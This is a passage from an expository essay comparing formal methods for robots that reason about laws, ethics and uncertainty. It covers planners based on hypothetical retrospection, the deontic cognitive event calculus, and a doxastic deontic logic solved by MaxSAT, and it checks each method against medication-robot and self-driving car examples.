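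The plan is also less obviously right than it seems. Kolker and colleagues write that it matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk, and they suggest that the remaining 0.109 probably comes from cases in which he steals the insulin and dies anyway. Carla's death fits the number better, because if the theft leaves her without insulin for 18 steps, her probability of dying is about 0.85, and 0.128 × 0.85 ≈ 0.109. On these figures, the plan has about a 13 per cent chance of getting Hal the insulin and about an 11 per cent chance of killing Carla.

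### Putting the law first

The planner's definitions allow a prohibition to rank above the other theories. If the ban on stealing is ranked this way, objections on Hal's behalf no longer count against waiting, and the planner chooses to wait. Kolker and colleagues did not test this ranking.

The absolute rule would also be very strict, because it treats any chance of a breach as a breach. It cannot distinguish a plan with a 1-in-1,000 chance of theft from one with a 9-in-10 chance. A medication robot under this rule would never hand over a tablet, since there is always some chance that the doctor has just withdrawn the prescription.

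Giving the agent an ordinary task as well can exclude lawful plans from the ethical comparison. In an extended version of the model, each step has a cost, some states are goals, and the planner discards any plan whose expected cost exceeds a budget. Kolker and colleagues made getting the insulin the goal and set the cost at 1 per step and the budget at 18.5. Waiting for the full 20 steps costs 20, so the planner discarded the only lawful plan before it compared any plans ethically. Every remaining plan involved theft, so comparing them could produce no legal objection. With Carla's life and the ban on stealing ranked equally, the planner chose to steal and reported a non-acceptability of 0.

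A care company could easily make this mistake by setting "patient has had her tablet" as the goal and giving the robot limited time to reach it. One remedy is to determine what the robot is authorised to do separately from weighing the downsides of its options, so that no such limit can remove the option of doing nothing.

The method needed little computation in these tests. The problem had 286 combinations of state and time, and the search explored 243 of them, or 271 with the goal and budget. Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a 2020 laptop. But the number of histories can grow exponentially as plans get longer, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

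### Combining theories that share no scale

Retrospection has an advantage when moral theories conflict, because Kolker's planner compares plans under each theory by that theory's own standard and so needs no common unit. Maximising expected value across theories requires deciding how many units of utilitarian harm equal one broken duty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this one of the central problems in the field. Following only the theory one finds most probable avoids the comparison, but it can mean ignoring a 49 per cent chance that an action is an atrocity.

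Hypothetical retrospection is less suited to uncertainty about what a law means. A designer could treat two readings of "with food" as two theories, one forbidding a tablet after milky tea and the other allowing it. But the planner doesn't assign probabilities to theories. Either the readings rank equally or one takes priority, so a reading that most pharmacists accept might carry the same weight as one that a single lawyer has suggested.

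Earlier work added probabilities to logic programs, which draw conclusions from written rules. In *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira revised the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, so that the five may help one another off the track. Each of the five has a 0.6 chance of getting help. Those who get help still die with probability 0.4, and those who don't are certain to die. Each person's chance of death is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the chance that all five die is 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.107. The program multiplies this by five to get about 0.54 deaths, which is less than the one death caused by diverting the trolley, so it lets the trolley run. If the chance of dying despite help rises to 0.6, the program diverts the trolley.

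The program's rules are readable and its probabilities are explicit, but its calculation uses the wrong event and ignores every case in which one to four people die. On the program's own numbers, the expected number of deaths is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, so doing nothing looks like a serious mistake.

Han and colleagues' courtroom example is more useful for law. A man has died on the track, and the question is whether somebody on the bridge pushed him deliberately. The program finds the suspect guilty if the probability of a deliberate push is above 0.95 and not guilty if it is below 0.6. If the suspect wasn't running and the bridge wasn't slippery, the probability is 0.97. With only the information that the bridge wasn't slippery, the program puts the probability at about 0.8 and gives no verdict until it has more evidence. A criminal court would have to acquit here, but a robot could well use a middle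 range in which it stops and asks when its authority is uncertain.

Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a more general framework. "Circumstantial dicta" are facts about the situation, such as a patient being in a critical condition, and "ethical prescripts" are aims such as preventing harm. The framework gives each circumstance *c* a probability and each prescript *e* a probability of taking priority in that circumstance. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

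U(*a*) = Σ P(*c*) × P(*e* | *c*) × u(*a* | *c*, *e*)

The sum covers every pairing of a circumstance with a prescript. The probabilities of the circumstances must add up to 1, which works when only one circumstance can be true but not when several can be true together. One of the paper's examples includes a critical condition and a history of heart disease, and a patient may well have both.

The formula also turns a legal rule into a weight. Suppose the medication robot knows that the prescription has lapsed. "Follow the prescription" has a priority of 0.7 and "prevent harm" has 0.3. Handing over the tablet scores −10 under the first and +30 under the second, which totals 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 30 = +2. If withholding it scores 0, the robot hands over the tablet and breaks the law. Upreti and colleagues want priorities to adapt to context, which makes sense for competing moral aims, but a patient's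 greater need does not by itself make a lapsed prescription valid.

### Why prohibitions and risk fit together badly

People face these difficulties too. Many moral theories include constraints, such as a ban on killing an innocent person even to save several others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that almost anything a person does carries some risk of breaking such a constraint. For example, someone driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. A theory that forbids every such risk would therefore allow hardly any action.

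If we forbid only actions whose risk of a breach exceeds a threshold, any particular threshold looks arbitrary, and risks also add up across actions. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman may shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose but not one who is doing it innocently. Suppose each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent and the threshold is 5 per cent. Shooting either one is permissible, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8 per cent. It would be strange if the marksman could kill them with two separate shots but not with a single bullet.

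Defenders of thresholds reply that the limit should apply to each person's risk of being wronged, which stays at 4 per cent for each skier. Critics answer that the problem returns when the same person faces repeated risks, as in the case of the medication robot. Suppose the threshold is 2 per cent, and each morning there is an independent 1 per cent chance that the prescription is invalid without the robot knowing. Every handover falls below the threshold, but the chance of at least one unlawful dose in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent.

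Another reply is to give the constraint absolute priority, so that the agent minimises the risk of breaking it before considering anything else. The agent would then give up any benefit to avoid the slightest extra risk, unless it also ignored very small probabilities. A less strict version caps the value of good outcomes. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total and killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000, no number of rescued people justifies a certain killing, but a risk of up to 10 per cent can be acceptable. However, once the total is close to 100, saving thousands more people adds almost nothing.

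Some philosophers doubt that any such calculation can capture a constraint. A person who recklessly endangers somebody may have wronged them even if no harm follows, so the risk itself matters, not only its possible results. Laws often reflect the same view. Dangerous driving can be an offence when nobody gets hurt, and a medicines rule may require a check of the prescription before every dose, even if the prescription has not changed. A robot can comply with a duty like that without estimating probabilities if its designers make the check a condition of acting rather than one more factor to weigh.

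## A calculus for beliefs, intentions and obligations

None of the systems described so far can represent a patient who nods because she expects the robot to report a refusal to her daughter. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have developed a logic that can, the deontic cognitive event calculus. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, list its operators, which include these:

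| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(*a*, *t*, φ) | Agent *a* perceives at time *t* that φ |
| K(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* knows that φ |
| B(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* believes that φ |
| I(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* intends that φ |
| S(*a*, *b*, *t*, φ) | *a* tells *b* that φ |
| C(*t*, φ) | φ is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on |
| O(*a*, *t*, φ, χ) | In situation φ, *a* ought to see to it that χ |

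The statement inside an operator can contain more operators. The patient's reason for nodding could be written like this:

B(robot, 8.10, B(patient, 8.10, refuses(patient) → tells(robot, daughter)))

The robot believes that the patient believes that if she refuses, it will tell her daughter.

The rest of the logic is the event calculus, an older system for reasoning about change, in which events cause conditions to begin or end. A prescription becomes valid when the doctor signs it and stops being valid when she withdraws it. The obligation operator could then express the rule that once the robot hands over a dose, it must record the dose by a set time. In principle, the full logic can therefore express most of what the law requires of the medication robot.

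### Why knowledge needs its own operator

Ordinary logic allows us to replace one name for a thing with another, which can cause errors in statements about what someone knows or believes. In an example from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, an agent knows that the owner of a certain knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the agent doesn't know that. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, a program can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts what we assumed. The calculus blocks such substitutions inside its operators.

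Consent also depends on how a thing is described. Suppose the patient agrees to take her usual morning tablet, but the pharmacy has mistakenly filled the compartment with a sedative. A program that swapped one description of the compartment's contents for the other would wrongly conclude that she had agreed to take the sedative.

### Rules of proof in place of possible worlds

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu define each operator by the rules for using it in a proof. For example, one rule derives "the agent knows φ" from "the agent perceives φ", and another derives "the agent believes φ" from "the agent knows φ". They reject the possible-worlds definition that logicians usually use, in which an agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible.

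*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) gives some of the reasons. On their view, an agent knows something only if it believes it because of a proof or argument, and a set of possible worlds contains no arguments. They also want a machine to be able to check every step of the agent's reasoning. New operators are easy to add because each needs only its own rules.

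The drawback is that there is less to check the rules against. Logicians normally test whether a set of rules is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood, by comparing the rules with a separate account of truth. Bringsjord and colleagues write that the usual question of soundness makes no sense for their calculi, since the rules themselves supply the meanings. It is therefore important to examine what the rules imply, and three of them would cause problems for the medication robot.

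- **Perception is never wrong.** Perceiving leads to knowing, and whatever an agent knows is true. If the robot's camera misreads a label, the designers must not count the reading as a perception, so somebody has to separate good readings from bad ones before the logic starts.
- **Agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs.** Suppose the patient believes that her tablet thins the blood, that blood thinners make surgery riskier, and that she has an operation on Friday. The calculus concludes that she believes the tablet makes Friday's operation riskier. She may never have put the three together, which is one reason doctors have to explain risks. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that real people do not reason this completely.
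- **Speakers are sincere.** If the patient tells the robot something, the robot believes that she believes it. A frightened patient who says she is happy to take the tablet therefore counts as happy to take it.

Designers could change these rules, and the later versions with graded belief relax the first. But the third rule gives the wrong answer in just the kind of case where a robot needs nested beliefs.

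### Where will Sally look?

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Anne puts an object in box 1 while Sally watches. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the object to box 2. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for the object when she comes back. Children younger than four or five tend to say box 2, where the object is, while older children say box 1.

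Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008), in *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology*, analysed the task with an early relative of the calculus, which they built as an interactive theorem prover. In outline, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Sally perceives Anne putting the object in box 1, so she knows, and therefore believes, that it is there.
2. Objects stay where they are unless something moves them, and Sally has perceived nothing that moved this one. She therefore still believes that it is in box 1.
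3. She wants the object, so she will look in box 1.

An observer who reasons this way believes, without contradiction, that the object is in box 2 and that Sally believes it is in box 1. With times omitted, the second belief is B(observer, B(Sally, in box 1)). A program that stored only the object's location would give the younger child's answer.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks*, extended the task to any depth. Suppose Sally secretly watches Anne move the object. She then believes that Anne believes that Sally believes it is in box 1. If Anne secretly notices Sally watching, the formula gains another layer:

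B(Anne, B(Sally, B(Anne, B(Sally, in box 1))))

Their automatic prover, ShadowProver, handles every such level by using its operator for common knowledge, which has a similar layered structure. No other system in this comparison handles nested belief nearly as well. However, *Seeing is Believing* formalises both the basic task and a second-order version in dynamic epistemic logic, which updates a set of possible worlds as events happen. Nested belief alone is therefore not a reason to prefer the proof-based approach.

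This kind of reasoning would have helped the robot that blocked both people walking towards the open hatch. The electrician knows about the hatch because she opened it, but the resident was elsewhere and probably doesn't. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) proposes something similar for a meeting room with microphones and displays. The room would keep track of what each participant has heard, warn people who are acting on outdated beliefs, and brief anyone who has stepped out.

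In all these cases, the program can work out what somebody believes from what she could see or hear. Consent is harder to judge, because a patient may be looking at the robot when it announces the name of the drug and still think that the tablet is a vitamin.

### Intentions on the trolley track

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used the calculus in 2017 to automate the doctrine of double effect, whose conditions HERA had also turned into formulas. They use the obligation operator to state that the action is not forbidden, and the intention operator to state that the agent intends some good effect and no bad one. A further operator expresses that one effect is a means to another. The net benefit is a sum of utilities over time and must exceed a set threshold.

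HERA did not need an intention operator because an engineer listed the intended consequences by hand. In the calculus, a program can derive that an agent intends to do something if the agent believes it is in a certain situation, believes it ought to do that thing there, and actually has that obligation. Stating this rule requires operators for belief, obligation and intention.

The program was tested on two trolley problems, in which a trolley is heading for two people who cannot move in time. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing that person in front of it. Being dead has a utility of −1 and the threshold is 0.5. To test whether a harm is a means, the program removes everything that mentions the person harmed and checks whether the good effect still happens. Switching still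 saves the two people when no one is on the side track, but nothing stops the trolley when there is no one to push. The pushed person's death is therefore a means, so the doctrine forbids pushing.

| Scenario | Formulas | Simulation without the action (seconds) | Simulation with the action (seconds) | Check on means (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 39 | 0.591 | 1.116 | 0.49 |
| Push | 38 | 0.602 | 0.801 | 0.055 |

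The checks on prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together.

The two scenarios differed only on the condition about means. Both actions passed the tests for prohibition and intention, so the experiment doesn't show that the intention operator changes any verdict. A better illustration is the paper's example of two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. The cars have the same options and utilities, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Hitting the dog satisfies double effect for the ordinary car but violates it for the one that intends to kill dogs. Criminal law often draws the same kind of distinction, since one act can be an accident or a murder depending on what the person intended.

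Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the test for means "far from perfect" and point out that it gives odd results when both effects involve the same object. Such cases are common in medicine. Suppose a tablet makes the patient drowsy and later lowers her blood pressure. If the program removes everything that mentions the patient, it also removes the fall in her blood pressure, so the drowsiness seems to count as a means to that benefit. The robot could then never give her a drug whose side effect comes before its benefit.

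*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a later version in which belief plays a larger part. The agent must itself believe that the action is not forbidden and that the benefit is large enough. This version also permits a harm as a means if the agent knows that the harm falls only on itself, so a robot could throw itself in front of the trolley. Stating these conditions in a program requires operators for belief and knowledge.

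The 2017 paper also expresses hope of checking systems built in other ways, including neural networks. Such a system would have to reveal its intentions and the prohibitions it recognises. The paper describes a complete black box as impossible to verify, because asking such a system what it intends means relying on an honest answer.

### Five grades of belief

The double-effect program had no way of handling uncertainty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, proposed five grades of belief, adapted from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

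1. **Acceptable:** withholding judgement is not more reasonable than believing the statement.
2. **Some presumption in favour:** believing it is more reasonable than believing the opposite.
3. **Beyond reasonable doubt:** believing it is more reasonable than withholding judgement.
4. **Evident:** it is beyond reasonable doubt, and only certainties are more reasonable to believe.
5. **Certain:** it is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe.

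Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined, but a program needs a definition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare probabilities when both statements have them. Otherwise, if the agent can prove both statements, the one with the easier proof is more reasonable. If it cannot prove both, the more reasonable statement is the one that requires the smaller change to what the agent already accepts. The last two rules are useful for nested beliefs such as "the patient thinks the robot will report her", for which nobody has a reliable probability.

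In a murder example, the killer is either Alice or Bob, whichever of them owned the gun at the time of the shooting. Alice owned it earlier. A detective can conclude that she did it by assuming only that she kept the gun, whereas blaming Bob requires assuming an extra event, such as a sale. This creates some presumption that Alice is guilty (grade 2). If the detective becomes certain that the gun never changed hands, Alice's guilt is beyond reasonable doubt (grade 3).

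A conclusion gets the grade of its weakest premise, and by default an agent can combine only beliefs that are at most two grades apart. *Machine Ethics for Autonomous Agents Bound by Law* presents this limit as a solution to the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a trillion tickets, it is certain that some ticket will win (grade 5). For each ticket there is a presumption that it will lose (grade 2), so by the weakest-premise rule there is also a presumption that every ticket will lose. The agent cannot combine this presumption with the certainty that some ticket will win, because their grades are three apart.

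Their own theorem seems to undo this. It states that an agent that believes something at one grade also believes it at every lower grade. The agent therefore has a grade-2 belief that some ticket will win and a grade-2 belief that none will, and nothing stops it from combining them.

The weakest-premise rule causes the problem because it doesn't account for how small doubts add up. For the medication robot, "today's dose is lawful" and "every dose this year is lawful" could get the same grade, although even a small daily risk of an invalid prescription can make the second claim very unlikely. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe the system as a work in progress.

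### Four reports on one building

In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues adapted the grades for an "adjudicator", a program that must decide what to believe when other agents disagree. In their example, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are preparing an attack in a disused hospital, but civilians may be inside. Before the squad destroys the building, the adjudicator must decide whether doing so satisfies double effect. It is unclear whether the good would sufficiently outweigh the harm.

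Here, one belief is more reasonable than another if more agents hold it. The table follows the conclusion "the good does not sufficiently outweigh the harm" as each report comes in:

| Latest report | Agents for the conclusion | Agents withholding judgement | Agents against | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone detects nobody inside | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Faulty low-altitude drone reports that a person is both inside and not inside | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
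| Radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repaired low-altitude drone sees civilians with a car engine | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The conclusion falls to grade 2 when as many agents withhold judgement as accept it, and to grade 1 when as many reject it as accept it. It returns to grade 3 once the repaired drone changes its report, and the adjudicator advises against destroying the building. The paper's definitions give grades 2 and 3 in the opposite order, but its results fit the order used here. ShadowProver took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds to reason about each report.

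The method can handle contradictory reports, and it records what each agent believes. Arkin's governor would have needed a person or another program to settle the disagreement first. But the adjudicator reaches the right answer partly by luck, because the two agents that oppose the attack contradict each other about the facts. The high-altitude drone opposes it because it detected nobody, and both later observations show that it was wrong. If the adjudicator discarded that report, one agent would be on each side and the conclusion would drop to grade 1.

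Bringsjord and colleagues write that their adjudicator decides by the strength of each agent's arguments, but in this scenario the grades come from counting agents. If the numbers were reversed, with two agents reporting terrorists and one reporting civilians, the case for bombing the building would reach grade 3. The laws of war require attackers to treat people as civilians when in doubt, and a two-to-one split among sensors leaves considerable doubt.

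### Proofs that may never finish

A program cannot always find out whether a statement follows from a set of formulas in the calculus. This limit already applies to ordinary first-order logic, which the calculus contains. If a proof exists, a good prover will find it eventually, but if none exists, the search may never end.

This matters for legal permissions because two of the double-effect conditions depend on the absence of a proof. For example, an action satisfies the condition on intention if there is no proof that the agent intends a bad effect. A robot with limited time would have to stop searching, and it might wrongly conclude that no proof exists because it found none in ten seconds. With 39 formulas the risk is small, but with a whole medicines code it could be serious. A safer design would require a proof that the action is lawful before acting, though doing nothing can also harm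 a patient.

The operators add to the difficulty. Govindarajulu and colleagues explain that treating them as ordinary predicates is fast but leads to contradictions like the one about Moe, while encoding all their rules in first-order logic is accurate but slow. ShadowProver uses a compromise called shadowing, which replaces each formula that begins with an operator by a plain symbol, so an ordinary prover cannot swap names inside the formula. If the ordinary prover fails, ShadowProver applies the rules for the operators, adds the results and tries again. In 2019, its developers had yet to prove the algorithm sound and complete relative to a core set of rules, or to compare its speed with that of other provers. Less expressive logics can require much less computation.

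### Who writes the formulas

In the trolley tests, the researchers supplied the trolley's physics, the utilities and the duty to save the two people. They say they would prefer the agent to derive that duty from more basic premises. In the hospital scenario, Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that they "took liberties" with what the sensors could perceive. They also expect the objection that people must write all this knowledge by hand, and reply that they plan to connect the system to existing databases of structured knowledge and let it form new beliefs by reasoning.

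Writing the formulas is hard even for specialists. The printed condition for "not forbidden" has an extra negation, so read literally, an action would fail if the agent could prove it permissible. In the 2019 paper, the table for the false-belief task lists the person who moved the object as believing that it is still in the first box. Readers can easily see what was meant, but a prover uses the formula as written. A care company that wanted to encode a medicines law would need someone who could read both the statute and the logic, and a second person to check the work.

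No system built on the calculus seems to have operated under real regulations, even since 2024. The demonstrations use trolleys, boxes and invented missions. Bringsjord and colleagues have a four-step plan for moral machines: choose an ethical theory, automate the reasoning, build it into a robot's operating system, and install that system in a physical robot. In the hospital scenario, they had completed only the first step.

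That scenario also shows how much law a formalisation can omit before the reasoning starts. To satisfy the condition that the action is not forbidden in itself, the formalisation includes the assumption that blowing up a structure is generally allowed. But the structure is a former hospital, and a military lawyer would want to know whether it still has any legal protection, who may authorise the strike, and whether the squad must warn the people inside. The calculus could probably express all three requirements, but the formalisation doesn't include them.

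## A logic in which duties depend on beliefs

A doctor has no duty to treat a neighbour she does not know is sick, but she acquires one when his daughter tells her. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (2006), Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan used cases like this to argue that many duties depend on what an agent knows.

The deontic cognitive event calculus could express such a duty, but a search for a proof in it may never end. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents a much smaller logic, with operators for obligation, prohibition and belief ("doxastic" means "to do with belief") but none for intention, perception or speech. It also sets out how an agent should choose when it cannot comply with every norm.

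### Norms with conditions

Engesser and Ciabattoni's main example is a self-driving car. They write "move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching" as O(r | e), where r means that the car moves right and e means that an emergency vehicle is approaching. If e is true, the plain obligation O(r) follows, a step that logicians call factual detachment. Similarly, the prohibition F(r | c) forbids moving right if a cyclist is on that side (c), so F(r) follows if c is true.

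The designer lists each conditional norm explicitly rather than writing the duty as an ordinary "if e, then O(r)". In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so on a road with no ambulance, "if an ambulance is approaching, the car must hit a wall" would be true.

If an ambulance is approaching and there is a cyclist on the right, both O(r) and F(r) follow. This is a contradiction in standard deontic logic, which has an axiom that nothing obligatory is also forbidden (given in the textbook chapter *Deontic Logic*). Engesser and Ciabattoni started from a weaker logic by the philosopher Brian Chellas, in which such a conflict is not a contradiction.

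Engesser and Ciabattoni also limit what a norm can require. An agent can have a duty to do p and a duty to do q, but not a duty to do "p or q". This blocks a well-known paradox in which the duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. The limit is inconvenient for law, since a rule such as "notify the doctor or the pharmacist" needs a separate symbol for "notify one of them". In return, the version of the logic without beliefs is no harder to compute with than ordinary true-or-false logic, and a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows. They expect the full version to be harder, but no harder than existing logics of several agents' beliefs.

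### Believing in a cyclist and failing to rule one out

B(car, c) means that the car believes there is a cyclist. Its dual, B̂(car, c), means that the car considers a cyclist possible, that is, it does not believe there is none. The definitions use possible worlds, which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu rejected. The car considers c possible if c is true in at least one situation that fits its beliefs.

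In this logic, an agent's beliefs can be false but cannot contradict one another, and the agent is always right about what it believes. Engesser and Ciabattoni concede that assuming this self-knowledge is controversial, but they defend the assumption for artificial agents that can inspect their own stored beliefs. The assumption is harder to defend for the people whose beliefs a robot must consider. As in the calculus, a patient in this logic believes everything that follows from her beliefs.

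The belief operators allow two versions of the prohibition:

- F(r | B(car, c)) forbids moving right if the car believes there is a cyclist.
- F(r | B̂(car, c)) forbids moving right if the car cannot rule one out.

Suppose a parked van hides the cycle lane, so the car has no belief about whether a cyclist is there. The car may move right if the rule forbids this only when it believes a cyclist is there, but not if the rule forbids it whenever the car cannot rule out a cyclist. The same distinction applies to Arkin's governor, whose rules did not protect a building that was only probably a hospital. A rule against attacking anything that might be a hospital would have protected it.

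A threshold is still necessary. The logic takes beliefs as given, so another part of the car must determine when a cyclist is unlikely enough to rule out.

The logic also distinguishes being bound by a norm from believing that one is bound. If the car has never received the rule about cyclists, the prohibition can apply to it without the car believing that it does, just as a law can bind a person who does not know about it.

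### The smallest worst case

Engesser and Ciabattoni define a problem for the agent to solve. The designer specifies the facts, the agent's beliefs, the decisions open to it and the relevant norms, and gives each norm a whole-number weight. The agent violates an obligation if the obligation is in force, its condition is true and the agent does not do what it requires. The cost of decision *d* in situation *w* is the total weight of the norms it violates there:

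cost(*d*, *w*) = sum of the weights of all norms that *d* violates in *w*

The agent may not know which situation it is in. It therefore finds the highest cost of each decision across all the situations that fit its beliefs, and picks the decision for which this worst case is lowest:

choose the *d* that minimises max cost(*d*, *w*) over all *w* the agent cannot exclude

In the example, the car correctly believes that an emergency vehicle is coming up behind it but doesn't know whether there is a cyclist on the right. The duty to move right has weight 1 and the ban on moving towards a cyclist has weight 2.

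| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The car stays where it is. With full information, it would stay if there were a cyclist and move right if there were none. Engesser and Ciabattoni call the choice based on the car's beliefs subjectively optimal and the choice based on the facts objectively optimal.

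Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, describe an anaesthetist who relies on a mistaken chart. The patient ate an hour before admission and dies because the anaesthetic is deadly on a full stomach. The anaesthetist caused the death, but given her justified but false belief, she did what she ought to have done. Lawyers and philosophers need both assessments. An earlier paper, *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019), likewise excuses doctors who fail to stop a patient's bleeding because they don't know how.

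Engesser and Ciabattoni use the worst case because assuming the best would be unrealistic, and because an average would treat situations as equally likely when they may not be. This is reasonable if the agent has no probabilities, but if it has them, using the worst case ignores them. If the probability of a cyclist is *p*, moving right has an expected cost of 2*p* and staying has a cost of 1, so a car that minimised expected cost would move right whenever *p* was below 0.5. A car that used the worst case would stay even if *p* were one in a million, as long as it had not ruled the cyclist out.

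Neither policy is attractive with these weights, since few people would want a car to pull into a lane with a 40 per cent chance of a cyclist in it. If the designer raised the ban's weight to 1,000, the expected-cost car would move only if *p* were below one in 1,000. The worst-case car would behave as before, because in this example its choice depends only on which weight is larger.

### What the weights can and cannot do

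Weights offer a simple way to handle duties that arise when an agent has broken another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that standard deontic logic has difficulty with these duties, even in an everyday case about a broken promise. Suppose the medication robot must hand over a tablet by nine and, if it fails, must tell the nurse. Whatever the weights, the total weight of the broken duties is greater if the robot does neither than if it misses the deadline but tells the nurse, so it has a reason to report its failure.

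A designer can also use weights to give a specific rule priority over a general one, as courts often do. But because the weights add up, a robot would break one statute with weight 2 rather than three company policies with weight 1 each. Ethan's ranking of concerns did not allow such trade-offs. Designers can reproduce such a ranking by making each legal norm outweigh all the policies together. With ten policies of weight 1, every legal norm would need a weight of at least 11. Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge that designers must choose the weights carefully when several norms interact, and legislation seldom includes numbers they could start from.

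### Rewriting the car's norms

The car's best choice can differ from the objectively best one because its norms refer to facts it may not know. Engesser and Ciabattoni give two conditions under which the choices always agree, provided that every decision open to the agent is consistent with the facts.

A problem is **local** if the agent's beliefs and decisions settle whether it has violated each norm. For each norm, the agent must have a definite belief about whether the norm is in force. The norm must govern something that the agent decides or has a definite belief about, and the norm's condition must refer only to the agent's beliefs. A problem is **truthful** if the agent has no false beliefs about anything outside its control.

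To make the car's problem local, they rewrite the norms:

- O(r | B(car, e) and not B̂(car, c)): move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is approaching and have ruled out a cyclist.
- F(r | B̂(car, c)): do not move right if you have not ruled out a cyclist.

Both norms have weight 1. They can never apply at the same time, so neither needs priority. If the car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist, the penalty is 0 for staying and 1 for moving right, whether calculated from the car's beliefs or from the facts.

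However, the two calculations agree partly because the rewriting changes what counts as a violation. If the lane is in fact clear, staying has a penalty of 1 under the original norms, because the car has failed to make way for the ambulance, but no penalty under the new ones. A car with a dirty sensor might never rule out a cyclist, so it would never have to make way.

The reverse mistake is worse. Suppose the car wrongly believes that the lane is clear, moves right and hits a cyclist. This problem is no longer truthful, but the car has not violated either of the rewritten norms, since the rewritten ban applies only if the car considered a cyclist possible. It would have violated the original ban, F(r | c). A builder could use the rewritten norms to choose actions and the original ones to assess them afterwards.

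Truthfulness matters more when the false belief is about a norm. If the car believes that a repealed rule is still in force, it may count a violation where there is none under the law, and so pick the wrong action.

### From norms to MaxSAT

Locality also makes the problem easier to hand to existing software. In a satisfiability problem, or SAT for short, a program looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Weighted partial MaxSAT divides the list into hard conditions, which must hold, and soft ones, each with a weight. The program minimises the total weight of the soft conditions that fail. The translation works like this for the car:

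1. The decision r becomes a variable that the solver can set to true or false.
2. The car's beliefs become fixed values. "Believes an emergency vehicle is approaching" is true, and "has ruled out a cyclist" is false.
3. Each norm gets a variable that is true exactly when the car violates the norm. For the duty to move right, this variable is always false, because the duty does not apply. For the ban, it is true exactly when r is true.
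4. For each norm, the solver receives the soft condition "this norm is not violated", with the norm's weight.

The solver sets r to false and breaks no soft condition, so the car stays.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that for any local problem, the solver's answers are exactly the best decisions given the agent's beliefs. If the problem is also truthful, the answers are the best decisions given the facts. The translation time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Solving the translated problem can still take very long in the worst case, although researchers have spent years improving MaxSAT solvers.

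The hard conditions also include any limits on how the agent can combine its decisions. A designer could use them to ban the robot absolutely from handing over a tablet without recording it, since the robot decides both whether to hand it over and whether to record it. Because the ban would not be weighed against other breaches, the robot could not break it to avoid any number of them.

So far, this is a mathematical result with small worked examples. Engesser and Ciabattoni have yet to implement the translation or test how well it works on realistic sets of norms. They also plan to extend the method to problems that are not local, which would include most laws as legislators write them.

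### A patient who expects her record to stay private

The logic also allows conditions about nested beliefs. Suppose a physiotherapist asks the care robot for a patient's record, and let s mean that the robot shares it. The robot has a duty of weight 1 to share the record when it believes a health worker has asked for it. A confidentiality rule of weight 2 forbids sharing unless the robot believes that the patient believes the record will be shared:

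F(s | not B(robot, B(patient, s)))

A more lenient rule would forbid sharing only if the robot believes that the patient believes her record will stay private:

F(s | B(robot, B(patient, not s)))

The two rules give different answers when the robot does not know what she expects:

| What the robot believes about the patient | Strict rule: cost of sharing | Lenient rule: cost of sharing | Cost of withholding |
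|---|---|---|---|
| She expects the record to be shared | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| She expects it to stay private | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing either way | 2 | 0 | 1 |

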